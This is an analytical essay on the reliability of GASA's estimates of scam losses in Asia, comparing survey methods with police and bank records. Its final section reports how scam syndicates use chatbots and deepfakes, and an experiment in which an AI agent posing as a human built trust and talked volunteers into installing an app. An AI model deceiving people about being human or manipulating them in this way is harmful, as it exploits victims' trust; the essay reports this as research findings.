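Surveys of sexual behaviour show that an average can be badly wrong even when nearly everyone tells the truth. Their results can be checked because, in a population with equal numbers of men and women, both must have the same average number of opposite-sex partners. Yet men report three to nine times as many as women do. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim 100 or 200 partners, and it almost disappears among the 90% of people who report fewer than 20. If a man with 50 partners claims 100, sixteen men with a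 typical number would have to halve their answers to cancel his exaggeration.

Surveys of scam losses have the same weakness, but no second group to check them against. A loss can't be less than zero, so an answer can be too low by at most the amount the person really lost, but too high by any amount. Losses are also very unequal. *The ripples of fraud*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports a median loss of about £50 to fake online goods, with only one victim in 20 losing £1,000 or more. For telephone scams, the median was about £500, and two in five victims lost at least £1,000. A small number of victims therefore account for much of the money, and the total depends on whether those few remember correctly, tell the truth and type the right number.

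Florêncio and Herley gave two examples of how one or two answers can distort a survey's estimate. In 1983 one wrongly recorded answer added US$1 trillion, or 10%, to the Federal Reserve's estimate of American household wealth. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, excluded two of nearly 5,000 answers to a survey on identity theft. Those two would have added US$37.3 billion to an estimate of US$15.6 billion.

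GASA seems to have made a small slip of this kind itself. *Measuring What Matters*, its May 2026 article on its new method, uses the example of France, with 2,901,896 victims and an average loss of €1,573. Their product is about €4.56 billion, but the article gives €4.65 billion. GASA probably swapped two digits, which added about €90 million to its estimate of French losses.

### How much one answer can add

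GASA surveyed 17,460 people in 13 markets, an average of 1,343 per market. If a sample of that size represented a billion adults, roughly the number in China or India, each respondent would represent about 745,000 people. One person who falsely reported a US$10,000 loss would then add about US$7.4 billion to the estimate, or more than 5% of GASA's total for Asia.

A false answer distorts the regional total much less in a smaller market. In Thailand, a false answer of US$10,000 adds about US$430 million, which is 23% of the Thai total but hardly changes the total for Asia. In Taiwan, with around 20 million adults, the same answer adds about US$160 million. The reliability of the US$136.5 billion therefore depends heavily on whether GASA surveyed a very large market. It did two years earlier, when GASA (2024) listed China, India and Pakistan among its 13 markets, along with Hong Kong, Indonesia,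 Japan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam.

Florêncio and Herley proposed a simple test of how far a total depends on a few people, which is to divide the mean loss by the median. They fitted a Pareto curve, a standard description of very unequal quantities, to several surveys. On this curve the share of the money W that belongs to the top fraction P of victims is:

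W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer α is to 2, the more unequal the losses. In a 2007 survey of phishing, the mean loss was 4.5 times the median, which implies that the top 1% of victims bore 59% of the losses. For complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the ratio was 9.7 and the share was 78%.

Malaysia is the only Asian market for which GASA's mean and median losses are both public, and the mean is 7.3 times the median. On a Pareto curve, that ratio corresponds to an α of about 2.08, with the top 1% of victims losing 72% of the money. Only about 270 Malaysians in the survey lost anything, so the top 1% is about three people. The Pareto curve may exaggerate their share. A log-normal curve, another common model for unequal quantities, gives them about 37% at the same ratio, but that would still mean more than a third of Malaysia's RM19.7 billion total depends on about three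 answers.

Florêncio and Herley advised readers to discard any estimate published without a median. GASA's public summary for Asia gives neither a median nor a mean, so by that rule readers should discard the US$136.5 billion estimate. The rule seems too strict here, since GASA evidently has the medians and published one for Malaysia. But GASA could answer much of the criticism by releasing the other twelve medians.

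Survey totals would be uncertain even if everyone answered honestly and accurately. Florêncio and Herley simulated 100 surveys of 1,000 people each, all drawn from the same population, in which wealth was as unequal as in the United States. The averages differed considerably, even without false answers.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) shows how large this effect is in a careful survey. Gallup questioned 5,173 American adults, and 5.8% of them, or about 300 people, had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. Their mean loss was US$4,371, which gave a national total of US$68 billion. Gallup repeatedly resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, and found a 95% confidence interval of US$33 billion to US$114 billion.

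If GASA's total were equally uncertain, its range would run from about US$66 billion to US$229 billion. The range may be narrower, because GASA had about five times as many victims in its sample. It may be wider, because much of the estimated losses could come from one very large market with perhaps 120 victims in the sample. GASA's public summary gives no range.

### Who answers, and what they remember

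A survey can also overcount victims if people who have lost money are more willing than others to answer questions about scams. If victims are twice as likely to take part, a true loss rate of 5% appears as 9.5%. Florêncio and Herley suspected a bias like this in the 2007 phishing survey, which found ten times as many victims as other methods did.

An online panel reduces this problem if the invitation doesn't mention scams, because people then agree to take part before they know the subject. But a panel leaves out people who aren't online, and its members are all willing to give personal details to a company on the internet. Weighting by age, gender and region can't correct for either. Some members also click through the questions quickly to collect a reward.

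Careless and invented answers distort a survey more when what it measures is rare. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% invent one, half of the apparent victims may be false. GASA's survey is less vulnerable because 9% of its respondents reported a loss, but if 3% of respondents invented one, they would still make up a third of the victims it found.

The answers to GASA's 2025 survey of South-east Asia strongly suggest that many respondents misread the questions. GASA asked whether various scams had "happened to you" and described most of them as completed acts. Blackmail, for example, meant that the respondent had paid money or given information because of a threat. The 3,916 people who had been in contact with scammers ticked nearly six of the twelve types on average, and 34% of them ticked blackmail. Those who ticked blackmail made up 22% of the whole sample, the same as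 the share who had lost money to any scam.

It is very unlikely that more than a fifth of adults in the region gave in to blackmail in a single year. Many of those who reported blackmail probably meant that someone had tried it, and GASA counted an "experience" whether or not the scammer succeeded. GASA calculated losses from a separate question about money, but the same people answered that question in the same 15-minute survey.

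Victims can also easily misstate how much they lost. GASA noted in its article on the new method that they may confuse promised profits with actual losses. Someone who paid US$2,000 into a fake investment and watched it "grow" to US$20,000 on a fake website may feel they lost US$20,000. In the FTC's 2006 survey, the median amount victims thought the thief had obtained was US$500, but their median personal loss was zero. Florêncio and Herley found that the survey's total apparently used what victims believed the thief had taken. People also misremember when events happened, so they can easily include a loss from fourteen months ago when asked about the past twelve.

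### Two changes of method in three years

GASA's estimate for 13 Asian markets fell from US$688.42 billion in 2024 to US$136.5 billion in 2026. The share of people worldwide who had lost money to scams fell from 25.5% in GASA's *Global Losses to Scammers Exceed $1 Trillion as 1-in-4 Lose Money* (2023) to 23% in the 2025 survey and 9% in 2026. GASA changed its method twice in this period, and the changes are large enough to explain falls of this size.

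The first change came in 2025, when Opinium ran GASA's global survey. According to notes on the UK edition by Cifas (2025), a British fraud-prevention organisation, Opinium set quotas, cleaned the data more strictly and excluded the highest 2–5% of reported losses. GASA's notes on South-east Asia don't mention excluding the highest losses, but Opinium ran both surveys within the same programme, only weeks apart, and probably treated the data in the same way.

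Removing a few of the largest answers can greatly reduce a survey's total. Florêncio and Herley calculated that including the top 5% of answers makes an estimate 1.9 times as large if losses are as unequal as American wealth, and 7.5 times as large if they are as unequal as the losses in complaints to the FBI. The 2024 total for Asia was about five times the 2026 total, which is within this range.

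In 2025 GASA asked all respondents how much they had lost. In 2026 it first asked whether they had encountered a scam, then which types, whether they had interacted with the scammer, and whether that had led to a loss. Only people who said yes at each step went on to the questions about money. They chose a range and then gave an exact amount, and those in the upper half had to confirm both answers.

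GASA then deleted answers that contradicted each other. It also deleted losses larger than a household's annual income, unless the respondent reported going into debt or gave a convincing explanation. Only people who claimed a loss could fail these checks, so the cleaning lowered the loss rate as well as the amounts reported.

The national results fit this explanation. In Malaysia, the loss rate fell from 32% to 14% in a year, while the share of people who encountered a scam fell only from 85% to 83%. In the Philippines, the loss rate fell from 31% to 15%. The Philippine total fell from 280.5 billion pesos, as reported in The Global Filipino Magazine's *P280.5 billion gone*, to 121.8 billion, almost entirely because GASA counted fewer victims. People in both countries could have suddenly become much harder to fool at the same time, but a new set of questions is a far simpler explanation.

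Thailand looks like a clearer case of a real change, because its total losses fell by 43% while the share of people reporting encounters with scams rose from 72% to 79%. That rise is too large to be sampling error, but the two surveys asked different questions, which may have brought different events to mind. In 2025 GASA asked how often people were exposed to scam attempts, and in 2026 it asked whether they had encountered a scam in the past year. Part of the fall in losses also came from GASA using a smaller population in its calculation.

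GASA's estimates have also fluctuated outside Asia. It put Danish losses at US$2.82 billion in 2024, up 62% from roughly US$1.7 billion the year before. A year later the estimate was about US$1 billion, according to *Fraudsters Steal $1 Billion from Denmark in 12 Months* (Rogers, 2025). The 2026 figure is 10.1 billion kroner, or about US$1.6 billion. The FTC's estimates of identity theft fluctuated similarly, from US$47 billion in 2004 to US$15.6 billion in 2006 and US$54 billion in 2008.

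These figures can't show whether losses are rising or falling. They are also too weak to support smaller claims, such as Rogers's in 2024 that a fall in the average loss per victim, of 40% in Singapore and 17% in Japan, was a sign that prevention was working. Only 206 Singaporeans in the 2025 survey had lost money, around US$440,000 in total, so one person who lost US$175,000 would account for 40% of the country's total in the survey. The first useful comparison will be between 2026 and 2027, if GASA keeps the same questions and rules for cleaning the data.

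### Checking the South-east Asian total

A fairer way to check GASA's total of US$23.6 billion for South-east Asia in 2025 is to estimate each country's losses separately, using GASA's national results and approximate adult populations. GASA's simple averages for the region, a loss rate of 22% and a mean loss of US$660, are no use for checking the total.

| | Adults (millions, approximate) | Lost money | Mean loss per victim | Estimated losses |
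|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 200 | 14% | US$114.80 | US$3.2 billion |
| Philippines | 78 | 31% | US$191.80 | US$4.6 billion |
| Vietnam | 73 | 20% | US$136.10 | US$2.0 billion |
| Thailand | 55 | 14% | US$354.00 | US$2.7 billion |
| Malaysia | 26 | 32% | US$1,035.00 | US$8.6 billion |
| Singapore | 5 | 21% | US$2,132.10 | US$2.2 billion |

The six estimates add up to a little over US$23 billion, very close to GASA's total, so GASA must have calculated the total country by country, and the arithmetic is sound. The US$660 figure is misleading because the mean loss, weighted by the number of victims, was only about US$280. About 19% of adults had lost money.

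The journalist Nguyen (2025), in *Singapore scam victims lead Southeast Asia in losses, averaging $2,132 each*, reported US$660 as the average loss per adult, but it was the average per victim. Spread over all adults, US$23.6 billion is about US$54 each. If adults had lost an average of US$660, the total would have been near US$290 billion, more than twice GASA's 2026 estimate for 13 markets.

The table also shows that the total depends more on some countries' answers than on others'. Malaysia has about 6% of the adults but more than a third of the losses, and that share is based on the answers of around 300 Malaysians. The arithmetic can be correct even if those answers were wrong.

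### What other surveys find

Other organisations have asked similar questions and got widely different results. The closest comparison is *Nearly Half of Reported Scam Incidents Go Unresolved Across Southeast Asia* (2026), a survey by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, in the same six South-east Asian countries. In it, 8% of consumers said they had been scammed in the past year, and 68% of those said they had lost money. Those who reported losing money were therefore about 5.4% of all respondents, a quarter of the rate GASA had found a year earlier and well below GASA's 2026 rates for Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines, which range from 10% to 15%.

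| Survey | Place | People surveyed | Lost money in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASA, 2025 | Six South-east Asian countries | 6,000 | 22% |
| GSMA, 2026 | The same six countries | Not in the press release | About 5% |
| GASA, 2025 | 42 markets | 46,000 | 23% |
| GASA, 2026 | 42 markets | 58,900 | 9% |
| Houtti and colleagues, 2024 | 12 countries | 8,369 | 15% |
| GASA, 2026 | United States | 3,110 | 9% |
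| Gallup, for 2025 | United States | 5,173 | 6% |

GSMA asked whether people had been scammed at all, and someone who lost a small sum to a dishonest online shop might not call it a scam. GASA's 2025 respondents went through a list of twelve scams before they were asked about money, which would have reminded them of minor losses and perhaps encouraged them to include doubtful ones. Some of the difference between the two surveys' results may also reflect who was surveyed.

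The two surveys' results were much closer on what happened to people who identified themselves as victims. GSMA found that 82% of those who lost money recovered none of it, so 18% recovered at least part, compared with GASA's 2025 figure of 22%. Surveys may therefore describe what happens to victims fairly well even when their estimates of the number of victims differ by a factor of four.

*A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024) was designed to compare countries. It used one question with four possible answers to separate people who had lost money to a scam from those who had been targeted but lost no money. On average, 15% of a country's internet users had lost money, ranging from 7% in South Korea to 25% in South Africa. Loss rates were higher in poorer countries, with a strong correlation of −0.73 between national income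 per person and the loss rate. The paper also criticises GASA's 2023 survey for using a sample that did not represent the population.

This study also used online panels, so it shares some of GASA's weaknesses. Gallup's panel is better in this respect because Gallup recruited members mainly by calling random telephone numbers, and sent paper questionnaires to those without an email address. Gallup's 6% is lower than the 9% in GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), partly because the definitions differ. Gallup counted identity theft only if someone had deceived the victim personally, while GASA's 9% covers "financial or data loss".

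GASA's result for the United States is within a few percentage points of the result from a better sample. This is reassuring about the 2026 questions and makes the 2025 loss rates of 20% and more look too high. It is much weaker evidence about the amount lost, because a survey can count victims correctly and still get their average loss wrong.

### Errors that make the total too low

Exaggeration can raise a survey total without limit, as the sceptics say, but other errors lower it. Many victims conceal their losses even in an anonymous survey. Houtti and colleagues cite studies in which only about half of known fraud victims told researchers they had been defrauded. Gallup asked only about each household's most costly scam, so its total leaves out any others.

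These errors can mask one another. Suppose 12% of adults lost money, half of them concealed it, and 3.4% of everyone else invented a loss. A survey would find a loss rate of 9%. It would also find 9% if only half as many adults (6%) had lost money, all of them admitted it, and 3.2% of everyone else invented a loss.

Sampling usually lowers the total as well. Very large losses are so rare that a survey with 129 Thai victims will probably miss the worst cases in the country. Most surveys of this size will therefore underestimate the mean loss, while a few that include an enormous loss will badly overestimate it. Florêncio and Herley acknowledged that a survey of very unequal losses will almost inevitably include too few people with the largest losses, but they emphasized false answers more.

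Deleting the largest answers protects a total against false answers, but it also removes real losses. Some people do lose their life savings, and those losses affect the total most. If the top few per cent of victims lose at least half the money, Opinium's 2025 rule would have cut the estimate by at least half even if everyone had told the truth. The 2025 totals may therefore count too many victims and too little money per victim.

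GASA's 2026 rule is better because it is based on whether a loss is plausible for that household. It still works poorly for pensioners, who may have a small income and large savings. A retired teacher who loses US$80,000 without borrowing would have to explain the loss well enough to stay in the data. A well-paid respondent could invent a loss of the same size and pass the income check.

*Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, a 2011 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, suggested that readers ask the producers of any such survey how they had overcome Florêncio and Herley's objections. GASA's May 2026 article answers the objection about false and confused claims fairly well, but it is weaker on sampling error and on who joins an online panel. A second question about the amount can't fix either of those problems.

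Encounter rates are much less sensitive to false answers than money totals are. In slides for a talk on the paper *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2016), Florêncio and Herley explained that election polls work because each respondent has one vote and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A question about encountering scams works the same way. One Thai respondent who answers it falsely changes the national rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while one who invents a loss of US$10,000 raises the national total by almost a quarter.

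Even an encounter rate depends on what people count as an encounter and how carefully the results are reported. GASA wrote in one place that three in four adults in its 2026 global survey had encountered a scam, and in another that nearly two in three had. But scam attempts are not rare in Asia on any reasonable reading of the results.

The estimate of total losses will stay uncertain as long as a few victims account for most of the money. A larger survey would help, though perhaps not enough. The US government questioned 56,480 people about identity theft in 2008, more than three times GASA's Asian sample, and Florêncio and Herley calculated that measuring phishing losses as accurately as that survey measured identity theft would take over a million people. The Federal Reserve dealt with a similar problem in measuring wealth using a much smaller survey. It questioned 3,824 ordinary households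 and added a second sample of 438 very rich ones, so that the people with most of the money were properly represented. GASA has no list of people with very large scam losses from which to draw a second sample, although banks and the police know who some of them are.

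## How the totals compare with police and bank records

Police records count each loss once, however large. In the first half of 2026, someone in Singapore lost about S$2.1 million in cryptocurrency to a social media impersonation scam. That case made up more than half of the losses police recorded for this type of scam, but only 0.5% of losses to all scams. In GASA's 2025 survey, one respondent with the same loss would have added more than S$10 billion to Singapore's total unless someone removed that loss as an outlier.

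Because of under-reporting, however, police records are better at setting a minimum than at giving a total.

| Market | Official losses | GASA estimate | GASA ÷ official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About S$1.1 billion (2024) | S$2.2–2.9 billion (2025 survey) | 2.0–2.6 |
| Malaysia | RM2.77–2.97 billion (2025) | RM19.7 billion (2026 survey) | 6.6–7.1 |
| Hong Kong | Over HK$3.5 billion (first half of 2026) | No total in GASA's public summary | – |

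The estimate for Singapore multiplies about 5 million adults by GASA's loss rate of 21% and its mean loss. It is a range because the currency of the mean loss is uncertain. GASA's page about Singapore gives S$2,132.10, but its regional report lists the same number among figures in US dollars. The official total for 2024 suits this comparison better than the 2025 total because GASA published the survey in August 2025 and asked about the previous twelve months.

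Malaysia has several official totals. Police put the total at RM2.97 billion, according to The Vibes' *Cybercrime losses near RM3 billion mark as online scams surge* (2026), and the central bank puts it at RM2.8 billion, according to Rowena's *Malaysians Lost RM2.8 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). A Khazanah Research Institute paper gives RM2.77 billion, according to Focus Malaysia's *Experts call for stronger safeguards as Malaysia loses RM7.6mil a day*. These totals differ by only 7%, far less than the gap between any of them and GASA's estimate.

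GASA's lower Malaysian total, the RM2.72 billion calculated from the median loss, is almost the same as the official totals only by coincidence. It is based on millions of assumed losses of RM738 each, while the police total comes from 66,204 cases with an average loss of about RM44,900.

### Singapore in detail

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) is detailed enough to show where the money lost to scams goes.

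| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 19,644 | 16,821 | −14% |
| Total losses | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million | −18% |
| Investment scams | S$178.9 million | S$169.8 million | −5% |
| Impersonation of government officials | S$132.9 million | S$90.8 million | −32% |
| Business email compromise | S$19.5 million | S$57.3 million | +193% |
| Job scams | S$64.0 million | S$34.9 million | −45% |
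| Phishing | S$30.0 million | S$9.6 million | −68% |
| E-commerce scams | S$7.0 million | S$8.3 million | +19% |
| Median loss per case | S$1,682 | S$1,350 | −20% |

Investment scams and the impersonation of officials made up 22% of cases in the first half of 2026 but 63% of the money lost. E-commerce scams, mostly what GASA calls shopping scams, were the most common type at 23% of cases, but made up only 2% of losses.

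In business email compromise, criminals pose as a supplier or a senior manager to divert a company's payments. GASA's survey of individuals presumably misses most of these losses. Excluding these losses, the total in Singapore fell by 27% rather than 18%, so the trend was better for ordinary people than in the headline figure.

That trend calls for caution because police may revise the latest figure upward. They initially put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, according to Nguyen, but have since raised the figure to S$500.2 million. As a result, the fall since the first half of 2024 shrank from 12.6% to 4.3%. If police raise the 2026 figure by the same proportion, to about S$450 million, the latest fall will shrink from 18% to 10%.

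The improvement may also have stalled. Police recorded 37,308 cases and S$913.1 million in losses in all of 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Subtracting the first half leaves 17,664 cases and about S$413 million in losses for the second half, and losses were almost the same in the first half of 2026. Losses are still about a third higher than in the first half of 2023.

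Most of the money comes from a few cases. The average loss in the first half of 2026 was about S$24,400, which is 18 times the median. About 790 cases, or 4.7% of the total, involved losses of S$100,000 or more. These cases would account for 47% of the money even if every smaller loss were at the top of its size band, and about two thirds if the smaller losses were in the middle of their bands.

At the rate police recorded in early 2026, roughly one Singaporean adult in 3,000 reports a loss of S$100,000 or more in a year, so a survey of 1,000 people will usually miss such cases. GASA's survey therefore covers a different part of the problem from the police records, counting many small losses rather than a few very large ones.

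Age makes this worse. People aged 65 and over were 14% of Singapore's victims but bore about a quarter of the losses. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) puts their average loss in 2025 at S$37,053. That average rose to S$42,347 in the first half of 2026. GASA's online panel may miss many people of this age, though scammers can still reach them by telephone.

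Hong Kong has a similar pattern. Police there recorded 20,613 fraud cases in the first half of 2026, according to 香港中通社's *香港上半年錄逾2萬宗騙案損失35億港元* (2026). Investment scams made up about a tenth of the cases and nearly half of the money lost. One 67-year-old businessman lost more than HK$80 million to a woman he believed was his girlfriend, over 2% of all losses police recorded in those six months.

### What the records leave out and what they may overstate

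Under-reporting is worst for small losses, so police records miss a large share of victims but a smaller share of the money.

Neither police records nor surveys can count losses that victims haven't yet discovered. The Hong Kong businessman met the scammer online in June 2025 and made several payments before he found that he couldn't withdraw his money. The same delay affects small purchases. In Singapore, cases involving Pokémon trading cards more than doubled to 605, largely because sellers took payment for cards that they promised to deliver months later. Late discoveries like these may be one reason police raised their figure for 2025.

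Official totals can also overstate what victims finally lose. Singapore's police counted S$97.7 million, or 24% of losses, as "recovered" in the first half of 2026. According to a footnote, they had frozen this money in the accounts of scammers or their helpers, and victims had not necessarily got it back. If victims eventually received all of it, their net loss would be about S$313 million. GASA also asks for losses before any recovery, so the gross figure is the right one to compare with its estimates.

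Payments that banks or police stop in time are not losses, because the victim keeps the money. Singapore's police list at least S$127.1 million in prevented losses separately. Malaysian banks blocked about RM1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, according to Visa's *Securing Malaysia’s Digital Payments Ecosystem in the AI Era* (2026). Adding that amount to the police total would raise it by 40% without including any more actual losses.

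Disputes with banks are a poor guide to total losses. Singapore's Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, which handles consumers' complaints against financial firms, received 1,515 fraud and scam claims in its 2025/26 financial year, up 18% (Chor, 2026, *Fraud, scam claims against S’pore financial firms rise for third year*). Police cases were falling at around the same time. There were more than 20 police cases for every claim, so the most likely explanation is that more victims were contesting their bank's decision.

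### Why police totals should not be multiplied by 25

GASA found that only 4% reported a scam to the authorities, but multiplying police totals by 25 is not a valid way to estimate real losses. One reason is that this method assumes one victim in 25 reports, and the 4% is almost certainly not a share of victims.

GASA's public summary for Asia mixes shares of all adults with shares of smaller groups, and it doesn't specify whether the 4% who reported a scam are a share of all adults. In its global summary, GASA uses the word "overall" for the shares who interacted with a scammer, lost money and reported a scam, so all three are evidently shares of all adults. If the Asian figures work the same way, 4% of adults reported a scam and 9% lost money, so up to four in nine victims may have reported. The equivalent for GASA's Taiwanese survey is three in seven.

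At most four in nine victims reported a scam, because some reports may have come from people who lost nothing, such as someone who forwarded a suspicious message to a police hotline. If half of the reports came from such people, only two in nine victims reported, and there were 4.5 victims for every one who reported.

Dividing recorded losses by the share of victims who report would overstate total losses, even if that share were correct, because people report large losses more often than small ones. The table below illustrates the size of this effect using Singapore's figures for the first half of 2026. Its reporting rates are invented, and set so that the feared one in 25 victims reports overall. Its recorded losses assume that cases under S$100,000 fall in the middle of their size bands.

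| Loss per case | Recorded cases | Recorded losses | Assumed share reported | Implied true losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under S$5,000 | 11,700 | S$17 million | 1 in 35 | S$595 million |
| S$5,000 to S$100,000 | 4,300 | S$122 million | 1 in 3 | S$367 million |
| S$100,000 or more | 800 | S$271 million | 2 in 3 | S$407 million |
| All | 16,800 | S$411 million | 1 in 25 | S$1.37 billion |

True losses are 3.3 times the recorded amount, although there are 25 times as many victims as recorded. Recorded small losses total only millions of dollars, so even a very large increase in them adds less than S$600 million. Multiplying all recorded losses by 25 would give more than S$10 billion in six months, or about S$2,000 for every adult in Singapore.

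The internet security company Netcraft makes a milder version of this mistake. It puts actual losses at 10 to 20 times the reported ones "because most people do not report scam losses". That would put Singapore's 2025 losses at S$9 billion to S$18 billion. GASA's report for 2023 estimated only $2.51 billion, which was one of its higher estimates for Singapore.

Shame may keep more victims from reporting large losses than the table assumes. But even if only one in three victims who lost S$100,000 or more went to the police, the total would still be about 4.3 times the recorded amount.

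### Too many victims in the surveys

A more serious problem for GASA is that its surveys imply far more scam reports in Singapore than police recorded. Its 2025 survey implies about 1.05 million victims there. In GASA's *State of Scams in Singapore Report* (2025), based on a survey from the year before, 68% of victims had not reported to law enforcement, so 32% had. That implies some 336,000 reports, but police recorded only 51,501 cases in 2024.

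The gap is even larger in Malaysia, where the figures come from GASA's improved 2026 survey. According to AsiaOne, 18% of those who experienced a scam did not report it to anyone, and 49% of victims who sought help went to the police. If both percentages apply to the 3.7 million people who lost money, about 1.5 million of them went to the police. The police recorded 66,204 online fraud cases, fewer than one for every 20 of those 1.5 million people.

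Some of the difference probably comes from how reports are counted. A respondent may count a call to a hotline as a report, police may combine several victims of one seller into a single case, and they may put some scams in other categories. But these practices are unlikely to explain a factor of 20. Either many respondents wrongly said they had gone to the police, or many wrongly said they had lost money. In both cases, the answers GASA uses to calculate its totals are less reliable than they look.

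If the 32% reporting rate is right and the police recorded every report, Singapore had about 160,000 victims in 2024, or 3% of adults. That is much closer to the 5% in GSMA's survey of South-east Asia than to GASA's 21%.

Overcounting victims inflates the total loss by a smaller proportion, because the extra victims mostly report small losses. This is why GASA estimates 20 times as many victims in Singapore as the police have cases, but only two to three times as much money lost. The estimated loss could even be about right, if the excess small losses make up for the very large ones that the survey missed.

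### What range is plausible

Singapore's true losses are probably between 1.5 and 3.3 times the recorded amount. The lower multiple assumes that victims report two thirds of the money they lose, and the higher one comes from the deliberately pessimistic table above. These multiples put losses for 2024 at S$1.7 billion to S$3.6 billion, and GASA's estimate of S$2.2 billion to S$2.9 billion is well within that range.

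The same multiples give RM4.5 billion to RM9.8 billion for Malaysia, so GASA's estimate of RM19.7 billion is twice the top of the range. It could be right if Malaysians reported only 15% of the money they lost. Recorded losses per adult in Malaysia are about a fifth of those in Singapore, which may be partly because Malaysians report a smaller share of their losses and have lower incomes. But GASA's Malaysian estimate also depends heavily on about three respondents with very large losses, and they seem the more likely reason it is above the range.

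Two markets are a weak basis for judging thirteen. If GASA's survey overstates losses everywhere as much as it seems to in Malaysia, the true regional total is about US$30 billion to US$70 billion. If it is as accurate elsewhere as it seems to be in Singapore, US$136.5 billion is about right. A range of US$30 billion to US$140 billion therefore seems reasonable, with GASA's figure near the top. A somewhat higher total would also be consistent with the Singaporean records, but only if very few victims report small scams.

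The top of that range is much more plausible if GASA's total includes China or India. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong, two of Asia's richest cities, record losses of roughly US$140 per adult a year, compared with less than US$30 in Malaysia. GASA's total works out to a believable figure of about US$55 per adult if it covers 2.5 billion adults, but nearly US$230 if it covers 600 million, well above the Singapore and Hong Kong figures. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that China, South Korea and Taiwan each lost billions of dollars in the last two years, which is too vague to narrow the range.

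GASA could check its estimate against police records with little extra work. It already asks respondents whether they reported a scam and how much they lost, so it could publish the estimated losses of those who went to the police. That amount should roughly match the police total in each market. If it were five times as high in Malaysia, GASA would know that something was wrong with its sample or its questions, and could correct the rest of the estimate.

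Banks could help even more, because far more victims report scams to them than to the police. A central bank could collect records of every payment that a customer disputes as a scam, including the amount, the type of scam and any money returned, and remove duplicates where several firms handled the same payment. These records would still miss cash and some cryptocurrency payments, but they would include many of the medium-sized losses that surveys measure badly and police seldom see.

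For small losses, a victim survey by a national statistical office would be better than an online panel. The office could draw people at random from a population register and visit those who don't reply. It could also include some people who have reported a scam to the police, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. It could then check how many mention the scam and whether they give the right amount. Japan would be a good place to start, since it has many more adults than Singapore and Malaysia combined and GASA lists it among the markets with the highest losses per victim.

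## What AI adds to scams

At its Bangkok summit, GASA "warned of growing threats from artificial intelligence", according to Saiyasombut's summary. CNA reported the warning as being that syndicates exploit "increasingly advanced technology to evade detection". Neither these accounts nor any other source gives the share of the US$136.5 billion that involved AI. GASA's survey could hardly measure that share, because someone who chatted with a stranger for a month seldom knows whether a person or a machine wrote the messages.

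Even that division would not show how much AI adds. Suppose a syndicate has 260 people chatting with victims, and AI lets each of them handle twice as many. If the syndicate keeps all 260 and finds enough new victims, losses double. If it gets rid of half of them, victims lose as much as before and the syndicate keeps more of the money. AI is involved in every scam in both cases, but it increases losses only in the first.

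### Which costs AI lowers

The best evidence on how syndicates use AI comes from people who worked for them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 145 insiders from South-east Asian scam compounds between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held senior or specialist jobs. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about large language models, AI systems that can hold a conversation, translate and write messages. All 34 people interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT.

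AI saves criminals a different kind of work at each stage of a scam. In targeted phishing, where a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get a click or a password, the slow part is learning about each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and composed a matching email for about four cents. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers an average of 34 minutes per target.

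Romance-baiting depends much less on this kind of research. Workers send many "wrong number" messages, ask whoever replies about their job and family, and drop people who seem poor or skeptical. AI can vary the opening messages, but fewer than 35% of the insiders described pilots of this.

AI translation saves scammers the cost of hiring people who speak the victim's language. Insiders said they used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. UNODC also found that AI translation had made new markets easier to reach, according to *Asian Online Scam Victims Lost Upto $114 Billion In 2025* (2026).

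AI could save scam operations the most work in conversations with victims. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with victims or built their trust, nearly always by text and from scripts. A worker can paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and get a reply in a suitable tone, which saves time and makes up for poor writing. In tests at a few syndicates, one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. The insiders knew of no operation that had handed the whole conversation to AI.

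Deepfakes are sound, images or video that AI makes to imitate a real person. They save scammers the cost of a human stand-in. At least three quarters of the 34 insiders described synthetic media such as face-swapping in short video calls, which reassure a victim that the attractive person in the photographs exists. Voice cloning also lets a caller pose as a particular person, such as the victim's boss, which few criminals could do convincingly before.

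AI can also build fake websites, but these were already cheap. A trafficking survivor who had been held in Sihanoukville said a copy of an investment platform, with its source code, cost a little over US$200. One victim of romance-baiting may lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a free website would make almost no difference to a syndicate's profits.

### Experiments with AI-run scams

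Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust without a human operator. For seven days, 22 volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners, believing both were people. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and added typing errors and delays to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partners 18%. Volunteers also trusted the AI more, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

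The result on trust is more convincing than the one on apps. Of the 22 volunteers, about ten (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Under McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, that difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The apps also differed, as the human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The human partners had neither a real scammer's months of practice nor the desperation of someone forced to do the work, and nobody risked any money.

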